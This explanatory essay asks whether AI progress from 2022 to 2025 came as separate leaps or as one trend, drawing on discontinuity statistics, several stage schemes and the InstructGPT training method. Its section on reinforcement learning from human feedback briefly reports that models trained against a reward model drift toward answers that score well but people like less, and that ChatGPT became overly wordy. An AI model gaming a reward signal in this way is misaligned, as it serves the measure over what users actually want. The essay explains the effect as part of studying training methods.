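# Chat models, reasoning models and agents: were the AI advances of 2022 to 2025 separate leaps or one trend?

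## What counts as a leap in AI capability

Most people first encountered generative AI, software that produces text, images, code or other material on request, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Commentators often describe the years since as a series of leaps. Chat models, which follow instructions and hold a conversation, came first. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, followed in September 2024. During 2025 attention moved to agents, which pursue a task over many steps by calling tools such as a web browser or a programmer's command line. Whether these were separate leaps or points on one trend depends on the measurements and on what "leap" means.

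Chat models, reasoning models and agents are all built on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for each fragment that might come next. The program writes by picking a likely fragment, adding it to the text and running the function again. The function's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which developers set through training rather than by hand. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly after each error. Post-training is any later training that shapes how the model answers or acts. Developers may show the model examples of good answers, or reward it for answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

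Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred exam questions with known answers. The frontier is the best score any released model has reached by a given date. It can never fall, and it rises only when a developer releases a model that beats the previous best score.

### Jumps, bends and thresholds

People use "leap" to mean at least three things. A level jump is a one-time rise in a measure above its previous trend line. A slope change is a lasting change in how fast the measure rises. People also call it a leap when a system crosses a usefulness threshold, the level of ability at which it becomes worth using for some job, even if ability rose smoothly.

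An invented example shows three different changes that might be called a leap. Suppose a frontier score starts at 100 and rises 6 points a year, reaching 112 after two years. Developers then introduce a new method. In case (a), the method adds 5 points at once, and then the old pace resumes. In case (b), it adds nothing immediately, but progress speeds up to 14 points a year. In case (c), the score keeps rising at the old pace and a year later reaches 118, which happens to be the level at which people start to use the system for their work.

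| Years from the start | (a) jump of 5 points | (b) faster pace | (c) steady pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| 2, just after the new method | 117 | 112 | 112 |
| 2.5 | 120 | 119 | 115 |
| 3 | 123 | 126 | 118 |
| 4 | 129 | 140 | 124 |

On a chart, the jump appears as two parallel lines with a step between them, the faster pace as a line with a bend, and the steady case as one straight line. The threshold can't be found from the steady case's data, so someone who knows the job has to add it to the chart.

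Users would experience the three cases differently. With the jump, the new model is plainly better on release, and later models improve about as much as they always did. With the faster pace, the first release may well disappoint, but progress over the following year increasingly surprises users. In the steady case, people try the tool, give up on it, and later return to find that it works. But a user who only checks occasionally whether the tool is good enough cannot tell the cases apart, because the score passes 118 in all three: two months after the new method with the jump, five months with the faster pace, and twelve months in the steady case.

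The two rates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Using data from September 2026, it fitted straight lines to the highest scores over time on its combined index of many benchmarks. The lines rose 6 points a year for models without reasoning training and 14 for reasoning models.

Statisticians who study public health have long dealt with the same distinction, for example when they ask whether a new law changed the number of injuries. Their method, interrupted time series analysis, fits a line before and after the event. The equation, as Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini corrected it in a 2020 corrigendum, has separate terms for a jump and a bend:

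$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 X_t + \beta_3 (T - T_0) X_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the score at time $T$, $T_0$ is the date of the event, and $X_t$ is 0 before the event and 1 after it. In the invented example, the baseline $\beta_0$ is 100, the old pace $\beta_1$ is 6 and $T_0$ is 2. The jump gives $\beta_2 = 5$ and $\beta_3 = 0$. The faster pace gives $\beta_2 = 0$ and $\beta_3 = 8$, because the pace rises from 6 to 14. On the steady line both are zero, even if the threshold matters a lot to users. A jump and a change of pace can also occur together, in which case both are nonzero.

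The tutorial *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) describes proposing the expected form of a change in advance as an essential step that researchers often omit. Arguments about AI progress are especially prone to this omission because they tend to start from a curve that everyone has already seen.

In a fourth possibility, the model's ability stays on its trend line and only the product or its audience changes. A company can put an existing model behind a free web page, cut its price, or build it into software that people already use. The number of users may then rise sharply while benchmark scores continue on trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), which reports on a survey of past technologies by the research group AI Impacts, includes a rough parallel from medicine, the use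 of penicillin to treat syphilis. Among patients who took their treatment, penicillin seems to have been little more effective than the previous drug, but it was much less terrible to take, which made treatment more likely.

### Counting the years that arrived at once

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, from the same survey, measures the size of a jump in years. The size is the number of years the jump would have taken at the old rate of progress, minus the years that actually passed since the previous record.

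$$\text{size of jump} = \frac{\text{new record} - \text{old record}}{\text{old yearly rate}} - \text{years elapsed}$$

In the group's example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new technology takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time avoids counting a return to trend as a discontinuity. If a field records no progress for a century and then makes up all the expected progress in a day, the result is zero.

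AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for discontinuities in 38 trends. It measured each one in years of progress at the previous rate, and counted ten years as moderate and a hundred as large. It called a discontinuity robust only if a researcher judged that the new point clearly broke with an established trend, since points in a noisy or sparse series often fall off the trend line. Twenty of the trends contained a discontinuity of at least ten years, and ten events produced large, robust ones. These figures are closer to an upper bound than to a base rate, because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps. Neither of the two AI measures, the rating of the best chess program and the error rate in an image recognition contest, showed a discontinuity of ten years or more. The contest data covered the period around AlexNet, the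 neural network that won in 2012, but the researchers had only two years of earlier progress for comparison.

On the invented score, which rises 6 points a year, a sudden gain of 5 points is a discontinuity of ten months. A ten-year discontinuity would require a sudden gain of 60 points. The frontier on Epoch AI's index rose only about 36 points between OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The ten-year cut-off is therefore far too coarse for a three-year period, and the fact that no AI release has cleared it would prove very little. Measuring gains in years of progress is still useful, because people can check and dispute a claim that an advance came ten months early more easily than a claim that it was a leap.

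Whether an advance counts as a leap depends on which past trend one extends. Grace used warships as a stand-in for ships in general to estimate how far the steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, was ahead of the trend in ship size. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a steeper, hyperbolic curve, which fit the warship data better.

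Grace's cases also show that different kinds of leap can occur together. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a clear example. In 1987 a new compound raised the record temperature by 140 years' worth of progress, and the pace then rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year.

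Steady progress on one measure can produce a jump on another when it crosses a threshold. The first aeroplane, in 1903, flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liners averaged a few years later. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. Planes kept getting faster, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until their range reached some 1,600 miles. When a plane first made the crossing non-stop in 1919, it was around four times as fast as the record liner. Crossing times therefore show a huge discontinuity, even though the speed and range of planes had improved year by year.

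### Why the cases are hard to tell apart

The first problem with real AI data is that there are few data points. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* notes that a slope needs at least two measurements, so an analysis needs at least two before the event and two after it. In the invented example, the jump and the faster pace give the same score, 120.75, seven and a half months after the new method, so a single model released that day would fit both.

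Two points are a bare minimum, and scores carry error. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, runs from 133 to 138, which is as wide as the whole jump in the example. For GPT-4, the interval spans more than nine points. In December 2025, Epoch AI searched four years of frontier scores for a bend, using 17 record-setting models. Its best estimate put the bend in April 2024, but the 90% interval ran from March 2023 to August 2024. Many models launched in that period, and commentators could credit any of them with the bend.

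Benchmarks also wear out. A score cannot go above 100%, so once models answer nearly everything, even a real speed-up looks like a stall. Researchers call such a test saturated. Evaluations are "being outpaced by the progress they were built to measure", in the words of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The distortion starts well before the ceiling. To combine mathematics tests into one scale, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer is

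$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the question, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose $a = 1$, $b = 0$, and ability rises from −4 to 4 in steps of 2. The chance of success is then 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Although ability grows at a constant rate, a chart of this one test would show almost no progress at first, then a leap, then a plateau.

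When models score near the top of a test, replacing it with a harder one makes room to measure further progress but breaks the series of comparable scores. When Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, it acknowledged that there is no single objective measure of AI improvement over the long term, and it had to judge each step on the benchmarks that mattered at the time. If every existing model scores zero on a new test, any first success equals infinitely many years of progress under the AI Impacts formula. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* therefore separates such cases from jumps in a trend already under way.

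The size of a jump also depends on how much time has passed since the last record. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that after another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. If ability in the laboratories rises at a constant 6 points a year, a release after ten months without a record adds 5 points in one day and looks just like the jump in the example. With a record every seven weeks, each release adds less than one point. Frequent releases can also make progress look faster, so Epoch AI ran one version of its analysis on scores it had interpolated between records.

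A new method can be a major technical change even when measured progress stays smooth. Transatlantic cables were copper before 1980 and optical fibre afterwards, yet AI Impacts found no jump in total transatlantic bandwidth between 1956 and 2018 equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Steady progress can even depend on new methods arriving as older ones stop producing gains. For AI between 2022 and 2025, what developers changed in how they train and run their models is therefore a separate question from whether measured ability jumped, sped up or stayed on trend, and each question needs its own evidence.

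## How commentators divide the years 2022 to 2025

Commentators disagree about how many stages these years had and when each began, mostly because some go by how developers trained the models, and others by what users could get done or the kind of product they used. The earliest of the well-known schemes came from a developer, OpenAI, which named its stages in July 2024, before most of them had arrived.

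### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI presented the scale to employees at a company meeting. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives short definitions of the levels from an OpenAI document. From lowest to highest, chatbots have conversational language, reasoners solve problems at a human level, agents can take actions, innovators can aid in invention, and organizations can do the work of a whole organization. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* reports that executives told staff the company was on the first level but close to the second. Two months later, OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model.

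Bloomberg's fuller definitions of the middle levels are much stricter. A reasoner does basic problem-solving as well as someone with a doctorate who has no tools, and an agent can spend several days acting on a user's behalf. A chatbot that runs a single web search takes an action, so it would count as an agent under the short definition but not the fuller one. People who use the same five names can therefore date the agent stage quite differently.

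The numbering also implies an order that the definitions don't require. Level 2 is defined by how hard the problems are and level 3 by how long the system can work, so a program that spent a week filling in simple forms would reach level 3 without reaching level 2. The levels are only ranks, so they don't show whether the step from chatbots to reasoners was larger than the next one, or whether either step was sudden. Google DeepMind researchers had proposed another five-level scale in November 2023, which grades how well a system performs, with tiers such as "expert" and "superhuman".

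OpenAI regarded its levels as a work in progress, and critics soon found gaps. In *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, Goldman (2024) asked where artificial general intelligence (AGI) was on the scale. None of the five levels is called AGI, although OpenAI's mission is to make sure that AGI benefits humanity. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, argues that the upper levels describe superintelligence rather than human-level AI.

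### Stages by what users can do

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, listed four leaps from a user's point of view in a post on X. *The Four Quantum Leaps*, an AI-generated news summary from gentic.news in March 2026, describes his list. The first leap was GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, in November 2022, and the second was GPT-4 in spring 2023. The third was reasoning models, which began with o1-preview and reached their full effect with OpenAI's o3 in spring 2025. The fourth was workable agents in December 2025, when capable reasoning models were combined with good harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and runs it through a task step by step.

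Mollick had used much the same criterion from the start, before anyone could see the later leaps. In December 2022, he wrote in *ChatGPT Is a Tipping Point for AI* that the new chatbot had "crossed a threshold" because it was "genuinely useful for a wide range of tasks". He added that earlier versions could technically do the same things, but much less well.

In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) gives an almost entirely different list of turning points for large language models (LLMs). He puts the first in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released its GPT-5.1 models. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was already nine months old, but Willison hadn't used it daily because he had to correct it too often. With Opus 4.5, its results were generally right.

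Willison's second point came in June and July 2026 with Claude Fable 5. He defines models of its class as those that can solve a problem by brute force if he sets a goal and supplies the necessary tools. The third, in September and October 2026, concerned 3D modelling and game design. In August, Fable 5 had built him a game that looked right but played badly. In the autumn he told Claude Opus 5.5 to make a different game much more fun, and it did so after 12 hours of playtesting and rebalancing. He is still unsure whether Fable 5.2, from November 2026, is a fourth point or "just another incremental improvement".

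Willison uses "inflection point" to mean a moment when he could give a model a new kind of work and expect a good result. This is looser than the mathematical meaning, a point where a curve starts to bend the other way. Like Mollick's first leap, Willison's inflection points mark when models became useful for certain tasks, so a programmer with easier or harder tasks might have chosen other dates.

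### Stages by training method

Dates based on how models are trained depend less on who is using them. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, describes the training recipe that the laboratories shared at the beginning of 2025. The steps were pretraining, then fine-tuning on example answers, then reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for answers that people prefer. He dates the last two steps to about 2022. During 2025 the laboratories added another major step, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which the model practises on tasks such as mathematics and programming puzzles and is rewarded when an automatic check confirms the result.

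Karpathy credits this step with most of the year's gains. He says it improved models so much per dollar that laboratories gave it computing power they had intended for pretraining. Models stayed about the same size, and developers ran the new training for much longer. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) also treats the method as central to the year.

Two broader schemes put almost no boundaries inside the period. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, divides AI history by whether laboratories make progress by trying out ideas or by scaling up a recipe they already know works. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, from November 2025, he calls roughly 2012 to 2020 an age of research and roughly 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. ChatGPT, GPT-4, o1 and the first coding agents all fall within the age of scaling, though Sutskever sees a shift during it from scaling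 pretraining to scaling reinforcement learning.

Sutskever expects another age of research because the supply of pretraining data is finite and he doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing.

David Silver, a key developer of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, divide the history of AI into three eras by the source of the training data: simulation, human data and experience. TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* names AlphaGo as an example from the first era and GPT-3 as the start of the second. In the third, systems learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, thought that this era was about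 to begin and might already have started. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by humans and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof-checking system.

Their argument for a new era is based on the limits of human judgement. People who rate a chat model's answers judge each one before anyone has acted on it. If the model finds a better strategy that the raters undervalue, training steers it away from that strategy. Rewards from the outside world, such as an exam result or a resting heart rate, avoid this limit. By this standard, ChatGPT belongs with GPT-3, because both learned from human text and human opinion, and reasoning models that learn from automatic checks are an early sign of the next era.

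### Stages by product form

In *A Guide to Which AI to Use in the Agentic Era*, Mollick separates changes in the product from changes in the model by distinguishing between models, apps and harnesses. The model determines how well the system reasons and writes, and it is what benchmarks measure. The app is the product a person opens, such as a website or desktop program. The harness lets the model use tools and complete work in many steps.

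For the first few years, users could ignore these distinctions because the app was a website and the harness did very little. By February 2026, when Mollick wrote the guide, the distinctions mattered a great deal. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, could answer questions in a chat window or write and test software for hours inside Claude Code, so a user who moved from one to the other would see an enormous change.

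The form of a product can matter more than the quality of its model. In February, Mollick counted Google's Gemini 3 Pro among the three leading models. By July, as Willison (2026) pointed out, Mollick had dropped Gemini from his recommendations because Google had no established product for handing long tasks to an agent.

| Scheme | Dividing lines | Main criterion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2024, as reported by Bloomberg | Chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators, organizations; no dates | What the system can do |
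| Mollick's four leaps, from gentic.news | November 2022, spring 2023, spring 2025, December 2025 | What users can do |
| Willison, November 2026 | November 2025, June–July 2026, September–October 2026 | What users can do |
| Karpathy, December 2025 | Chat training from about 2022; training on checkable tasks in 2025 | Training method |
| Sutskever to Patel, November 2025 | 2012, 2020, 2025 | What drives progress in training |
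| Silver and Sutton, 2025 | Simulation, human data, experience; the last just beginning | Source of training data |

The table simplifies Karpathy's view, since he uses all three criteria in one review. His item on verifiable rewards is about training. His praise for Claude Code as a "new, distinct paradigm of interaction with an AI" is about the product. He also writes that in 2025 AI crossed the threshold of ability at which people could build impressive programs just by describing them in English. These changes happened in the same year, but each could have happened without the others.

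### Where the dividing lines conflict

Only Mollick lists GPT-4 as a separate stage. OpenAI's executives still placed the company on the first level of their scale, chatbots, in July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4 came out, so their scale doesn't separate it from GPT-3.5. Karpathy doesn't put a break there either, because he treats the training recipe as stable from about 2022 until 2025. Yet many users would agree with Mollick. In his later essay *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), he calls GPT-4 the model that most people remember from their first couple of years with AI. A scheme based on training methods won't mark an improvement that comes from more of the same kind of training, even if it matters a great deal to users.

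The start of reasoning models can be dated to o1 or o3. Willison (2025) dates what he calls the reasoning revolution to September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1. Karpathy agrees that o1 was the first demonstration of the new training, but he places the "obvious point of inflection" at o3, when people could feel the difference. Mollick's third leap spans the period from o1 to o3. However, in *Sign of the future*, an April 2026 essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he referred in passing to o3 as OpenAI's first reasoning model.

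OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, about seven months after o1-preview. A historian tracking methods would start a new period with o1-preview, while one tracking how people used the models would start it with o3. Users' impressions of o3 can't show whether progress had sped up or the models had simply become good enough to be useful.

It is harder to decide whether agents are a stage at all. OpenAI gives them their own level. Karpathy describes Claude Code as stringing together tool use and reasoning over an extended task, which makes an agent largely a way of using a reasoning model. Mollick's fourth leap is also a combination of model and harness. Willison had the same product available for nine months and came to rely on it because of a better model. The product also changed during those months, though, so his experience can't show how much of the improvement came from the model.

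Silver and Sutton would draw the line elsewhere, at the point where a model learns from its own actions. Merely attaching tools to a chatbot wouldn't be enough. Language models could already call other software before 2025, but at first they learned to do so mostly from human examples. Later systems increasingly learned by running code and observing what happened.

Even writers who treat agents as a stage disagree about when it began. Karpathy considers Claude Code, which Anthropic introduced in February 2025, the first convincing agent. Willison dates the stage to November and Mollick to December. But Mollick had already written on 18 November, after trying Google's Gemini 3, that the era of the chatbot was "turning into the era of the digital coworker" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Six days later, Anthropic released the model that convinced Willison.

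### The argument for one smooth trend

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that AI improved steadily throughout the period and that talk of breakthroughs misdescribes it. His essay "The Adolescence of Technology" is dated 26 January 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). In it, he writes that public opinion swings every few months between believing that AI is "hitting a wall" and expecting a breakthrough to change everything, but that throughout these swings there has been "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities" (quoted in Lockwood, *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*).

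He gave his reasons a few weeks later in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei*. In 2017 he wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in which he argued that clever new techniques matter very little compared with a short list of ingredients: computing power, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training, a goal that developers can keep training towards at ever larger scale, and numerical stability. Predicting text is one such goal and earning rewards is another. Amodei therefore sees reinforcement learning as a further use of the same approach, and calls it "a red herring" to treat reinforcement learning as different from pretraining in how models learn to generalise.

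As evidence, he cites results from other companies in which a model's score on mathematics contests is log-linear in the length of training, and says Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks. Log-linear means that each doubling of training adds the same number of points. If $C$ is the amount of training, $b$ the points gained per doubling and $d$ the years that developers take to double it, then

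$$S = a + b\log_2 C, \qquad \text{points gained per year} = \frac{b}{d}$$

If a model's score rises 3 points each time training doubles, and training doubles every six months (both figures are invented), the score rises by a steady 6 points a year, which fits Amodei's picture well. If developers then adopt a kind of training that they can double every three months, the score rises by 12 points a year, although each doubling still adds 3 points. So reinforcement learning could follow the same law as pretraining, as Amodei believes, and the rate of improvement could still change.

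Karpathy describes longer training runs and more ability per dollar in 2025, which could produce such a bend. Silver and Sutton thought progress from human data alone was already slowing. If so, the new training may have partly replaced those shrinking gains, and the bend might not appear. Amodei, however, says pretraining was still producing gains. Patel objected that no one has published a scaling law for reinforcement learning comparable to those for pretraining, so outsiders have little evidence for checking either account.

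Amodei measures progress informally. He describes models advancing from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student, and then to the beginnings of doctoral and professional work, on the schedule he expected, give or take a year or two. A margin that wide could hide any of the leaps on Mollick's list. Lockwood similarly objects that if a trend only has to be smooth from a distance, its defenders can keep reinterpreting it so that it survives, as he thinks people did with Moore's law, the rule of thumb about the growing number of components on a chip.

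In *30 Months on the Exponential*, Mollick contrasts an era of chatbots with an era of agents, but he also calls gains on one measure "startlingly regular". The measure, from the research organisation METR, estimates how much human work an AI system can do from a single prompt with at least a 50% chance of success. Mollick reports that the figure doubled eight times, from four minutes to about 17 hours ($4 \times 2^8 = 1{,}024$ minutes).

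Regular doubling may also explain why he wrote in April 2026 that "the size of the leaps grows each new release cycle". The first of the eight doublings adds four minutes of work and the last adds more than eight hours. A user who thinks in hours saved would feel the leaps getting bigger, even though the same figures form a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

In an interview with the AI company Sana Labs, however, Mollick called the arrival of reasoning models a "sudden leap or change in the shape of the frontier", because they were good at things that earlier models did badly. He said that most of the time abilities simply keep improving. In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick (2025) argues that the effects of this improvement can still be abrupt, because a very capable system can't take over a job if it fails at one essential part of it. Once developers fix that part, whole categories of work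 can open up to AI.

Suppose a job has ten independent steps that must all succeed, and a model has a 99% chance of success on nine of them but only 50% on the tenth. It completes the job 46% of the time. Improving the tenth step alone to 99% raises the completion rate to 90%.

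## ChatGPT and the training of chat models, 2022

A model trained only to predict text often won't do what someone asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in French. Asked for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, replies with three more writing exercises. This is a sensible prediction, because on the web one writing exercise often follows another. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* that the original GPT-3 often gave nothing they could score when they removed the word "Answer" from the end of their prompts.

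Skilled users got around this with few-shot prompts: they typed several solved examples and let the model continue the pattern. Chat training made such prompts much less necessary. OpenAI developed most of the training method on its InstructGPT models, which it released in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and rewards

The InstructGPT team hired about 40 contractors and took most of its prompts from requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's website for developers. In the first stage, called supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to predict those answers. The task is still text prediction, but every training example now shows an assistant doing what someone asked.

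In the second stage, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. The team used the pairs to train a separate network, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For each pair, the training loss is

$$-\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

Here $s_w$ is the reward model's score for the answer that the contractor preferred, and $s_l$ is its score for the other answer. Each score is a value of $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $\theta$ the reward model's adjustable numbers. The function $\sigma$, the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI used for test questions, turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance of that preference is 88% and the loss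 is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the chance is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Training minimizes the average loss, averaging first over the pairs from each prompt so that a prompt with nine ranked answers counts no more than one with four.

The reward model can only be as consistent as the contractors whose preferences it learns, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some contractors' preferences correctly predicted the other contractors' preferred answers about 70% of the time.

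The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model to earn higher scores. Nobody has to write or rank anything at this point. The quantity that the algorithm tries to increase is

$$E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\Big[\log \pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(x)\Big]$$

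The first average runs over prompts $x$ and the answers $y$ that the model currently writes to them. $\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability of an answer under the model in training, with adjustable numbers $\phi$, and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is its probability under the model from the first stage. The logarithm of their ratio measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. If $\beta$ were 0.1 (an invented value) and an answer had become 100 times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty would be $0.1 \times \log 100$, or 0.46 points of reward.

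The penalty is there because a poor answer can still get a high score from the reward model. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which compares several methods of learning from human feedback, reports that as training against a reward model continued, people liked the answers more at first but eventually liked them less. ChatGPT had a mild form of this problem. OpenAI (2022) admitted in its launch post that the chatbot was often too wordy, partly because its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. OpenAI also acknowledged that this stage of training had no source of truth. Developers later narrowed that gap for mathematics and code by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check.

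The last term of the formula adds ordinary text prediction on the pretraining text, $D_{\text{pretrain}}$, with weight $\gamma$. Without this term, InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on several standard benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation. The team called this drop an "alignment tax", and adding the term reversed most of it.

### What the InstructGPT study found

Ouyang and colleagues trained models of three sizes and had contractors compare their answers with GPT-3's, using prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers) to answers from the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only what is in the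 source text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Two features of the design could have biased the results in InstructGPT's favor. The contractors who judged the answers had also supplied the training data, and the test prompts came from people who were already using an instruction-following model. The team checked for these biases by using a separate group of contractors and by testing on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Both checks produced similar results.

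GPT-3 lost many comparisons because it didn't do what the prompt asked. A rater who asks for a story, for example, will prefer a mediocre one to three writing exercises. The small model could therefore win without having learned as much as the large one. GPT-3 could do much more than its default answers suggested. In one of the study's examples, it was asked what a list does in a short piece of code and replied with four multiple-choice options, but on repeated tries it answered the question about half the time.

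Few-shot prompts give a rough estimate of how much of the gain was ability that GPT-3 already had. Two of the researchers held a contest in which each spent an hour looking for text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. With the winning text in front of every prompt, GPT-3 lost 71% of comparisons with InstructGPT instead of 85%. On the reward model's scale, where the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds of winning a comparison, InstructGPT's lead fell from 1.73 to 0.90, so an hour or two of looking for a better prompt closed about half the gap.

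The amount of computation used in training also suggests that most of the ability came from pretraining. For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. More than 96% of the data for these two stages was in English and very little of it concerned code, yet InstructGPT got better at following instructions in French and answering questions about programs. It must therefore have learned some French and programming during pretraining.

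*AlpacaFarm* provides similar evidence. People compared models' answers with those of text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's models for developers. They preferred the answers of LLaMA 7B, a small model without chat training, only 6.5% of the time. Supervised training on 10,000 examples raised the figure to 44%, and further training on human comparisons raised it to 55%. Using 52,000 examples in the supervised stage gave 41%, slightly less than using 10,000. If the examples had mainly taught the model new knowledge, using five times as many should have raised the figure.

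Post-training can still raise scores on ordinary tests. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, found that learning from human feedback tended to improve the benchmark results of large models and worsen those of small ones. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) compared 30 models and ranked an instruction-trained Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters among the three most accurate, alongside an untuned model ten times its size. So, at least for larger models, the training did somewhat more than bring out abilities the models already had, though its effect on scores was much smaller and less consistent than its effect on raters' judgments.

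### What was new on 30 November 2022

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same method as InstructGPT. Its trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the company mixed these with the InstructGPT data. The underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training in early 2022. According to AIwire (2022), OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-3.5 before, but developers had been using models from the series for months under other names.

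In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), four of the people who built ChatGPT discussed its launch three months later. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said ChatGPT was "not a fundamentally more capable model than what we had previously" and that the same basic models had been open to developers for almost a year. John Schulman, a co-founder, said standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". Liam Fedus recalled that the team hadn't wanted to oversell it as a fundamental advance.

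People who work on a system every day may be poor judges of how new it is. Sandhini Agarwal, another of the four, said the team tends to forget how surprising the models are to outsiders. But tests by other researchers support Schulman. Ye and colleagues ran six OpenAI models on 21 sets of language tasks and found that gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT's model sold to developers, did about as well as text-davinci-003 on most and worse on a few.

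Scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, show no jump in November either. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives 70.0% for GPT-3.5, 70.7% for the best comparable result from another laboratory and 75.2% for the best specially tuned model. In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* had reported 67.6% for DeepMind's Chinchilla. That was already above the 63.4% that expert forecasters expected for June 2023, but hardly anyone outside the field noticed.

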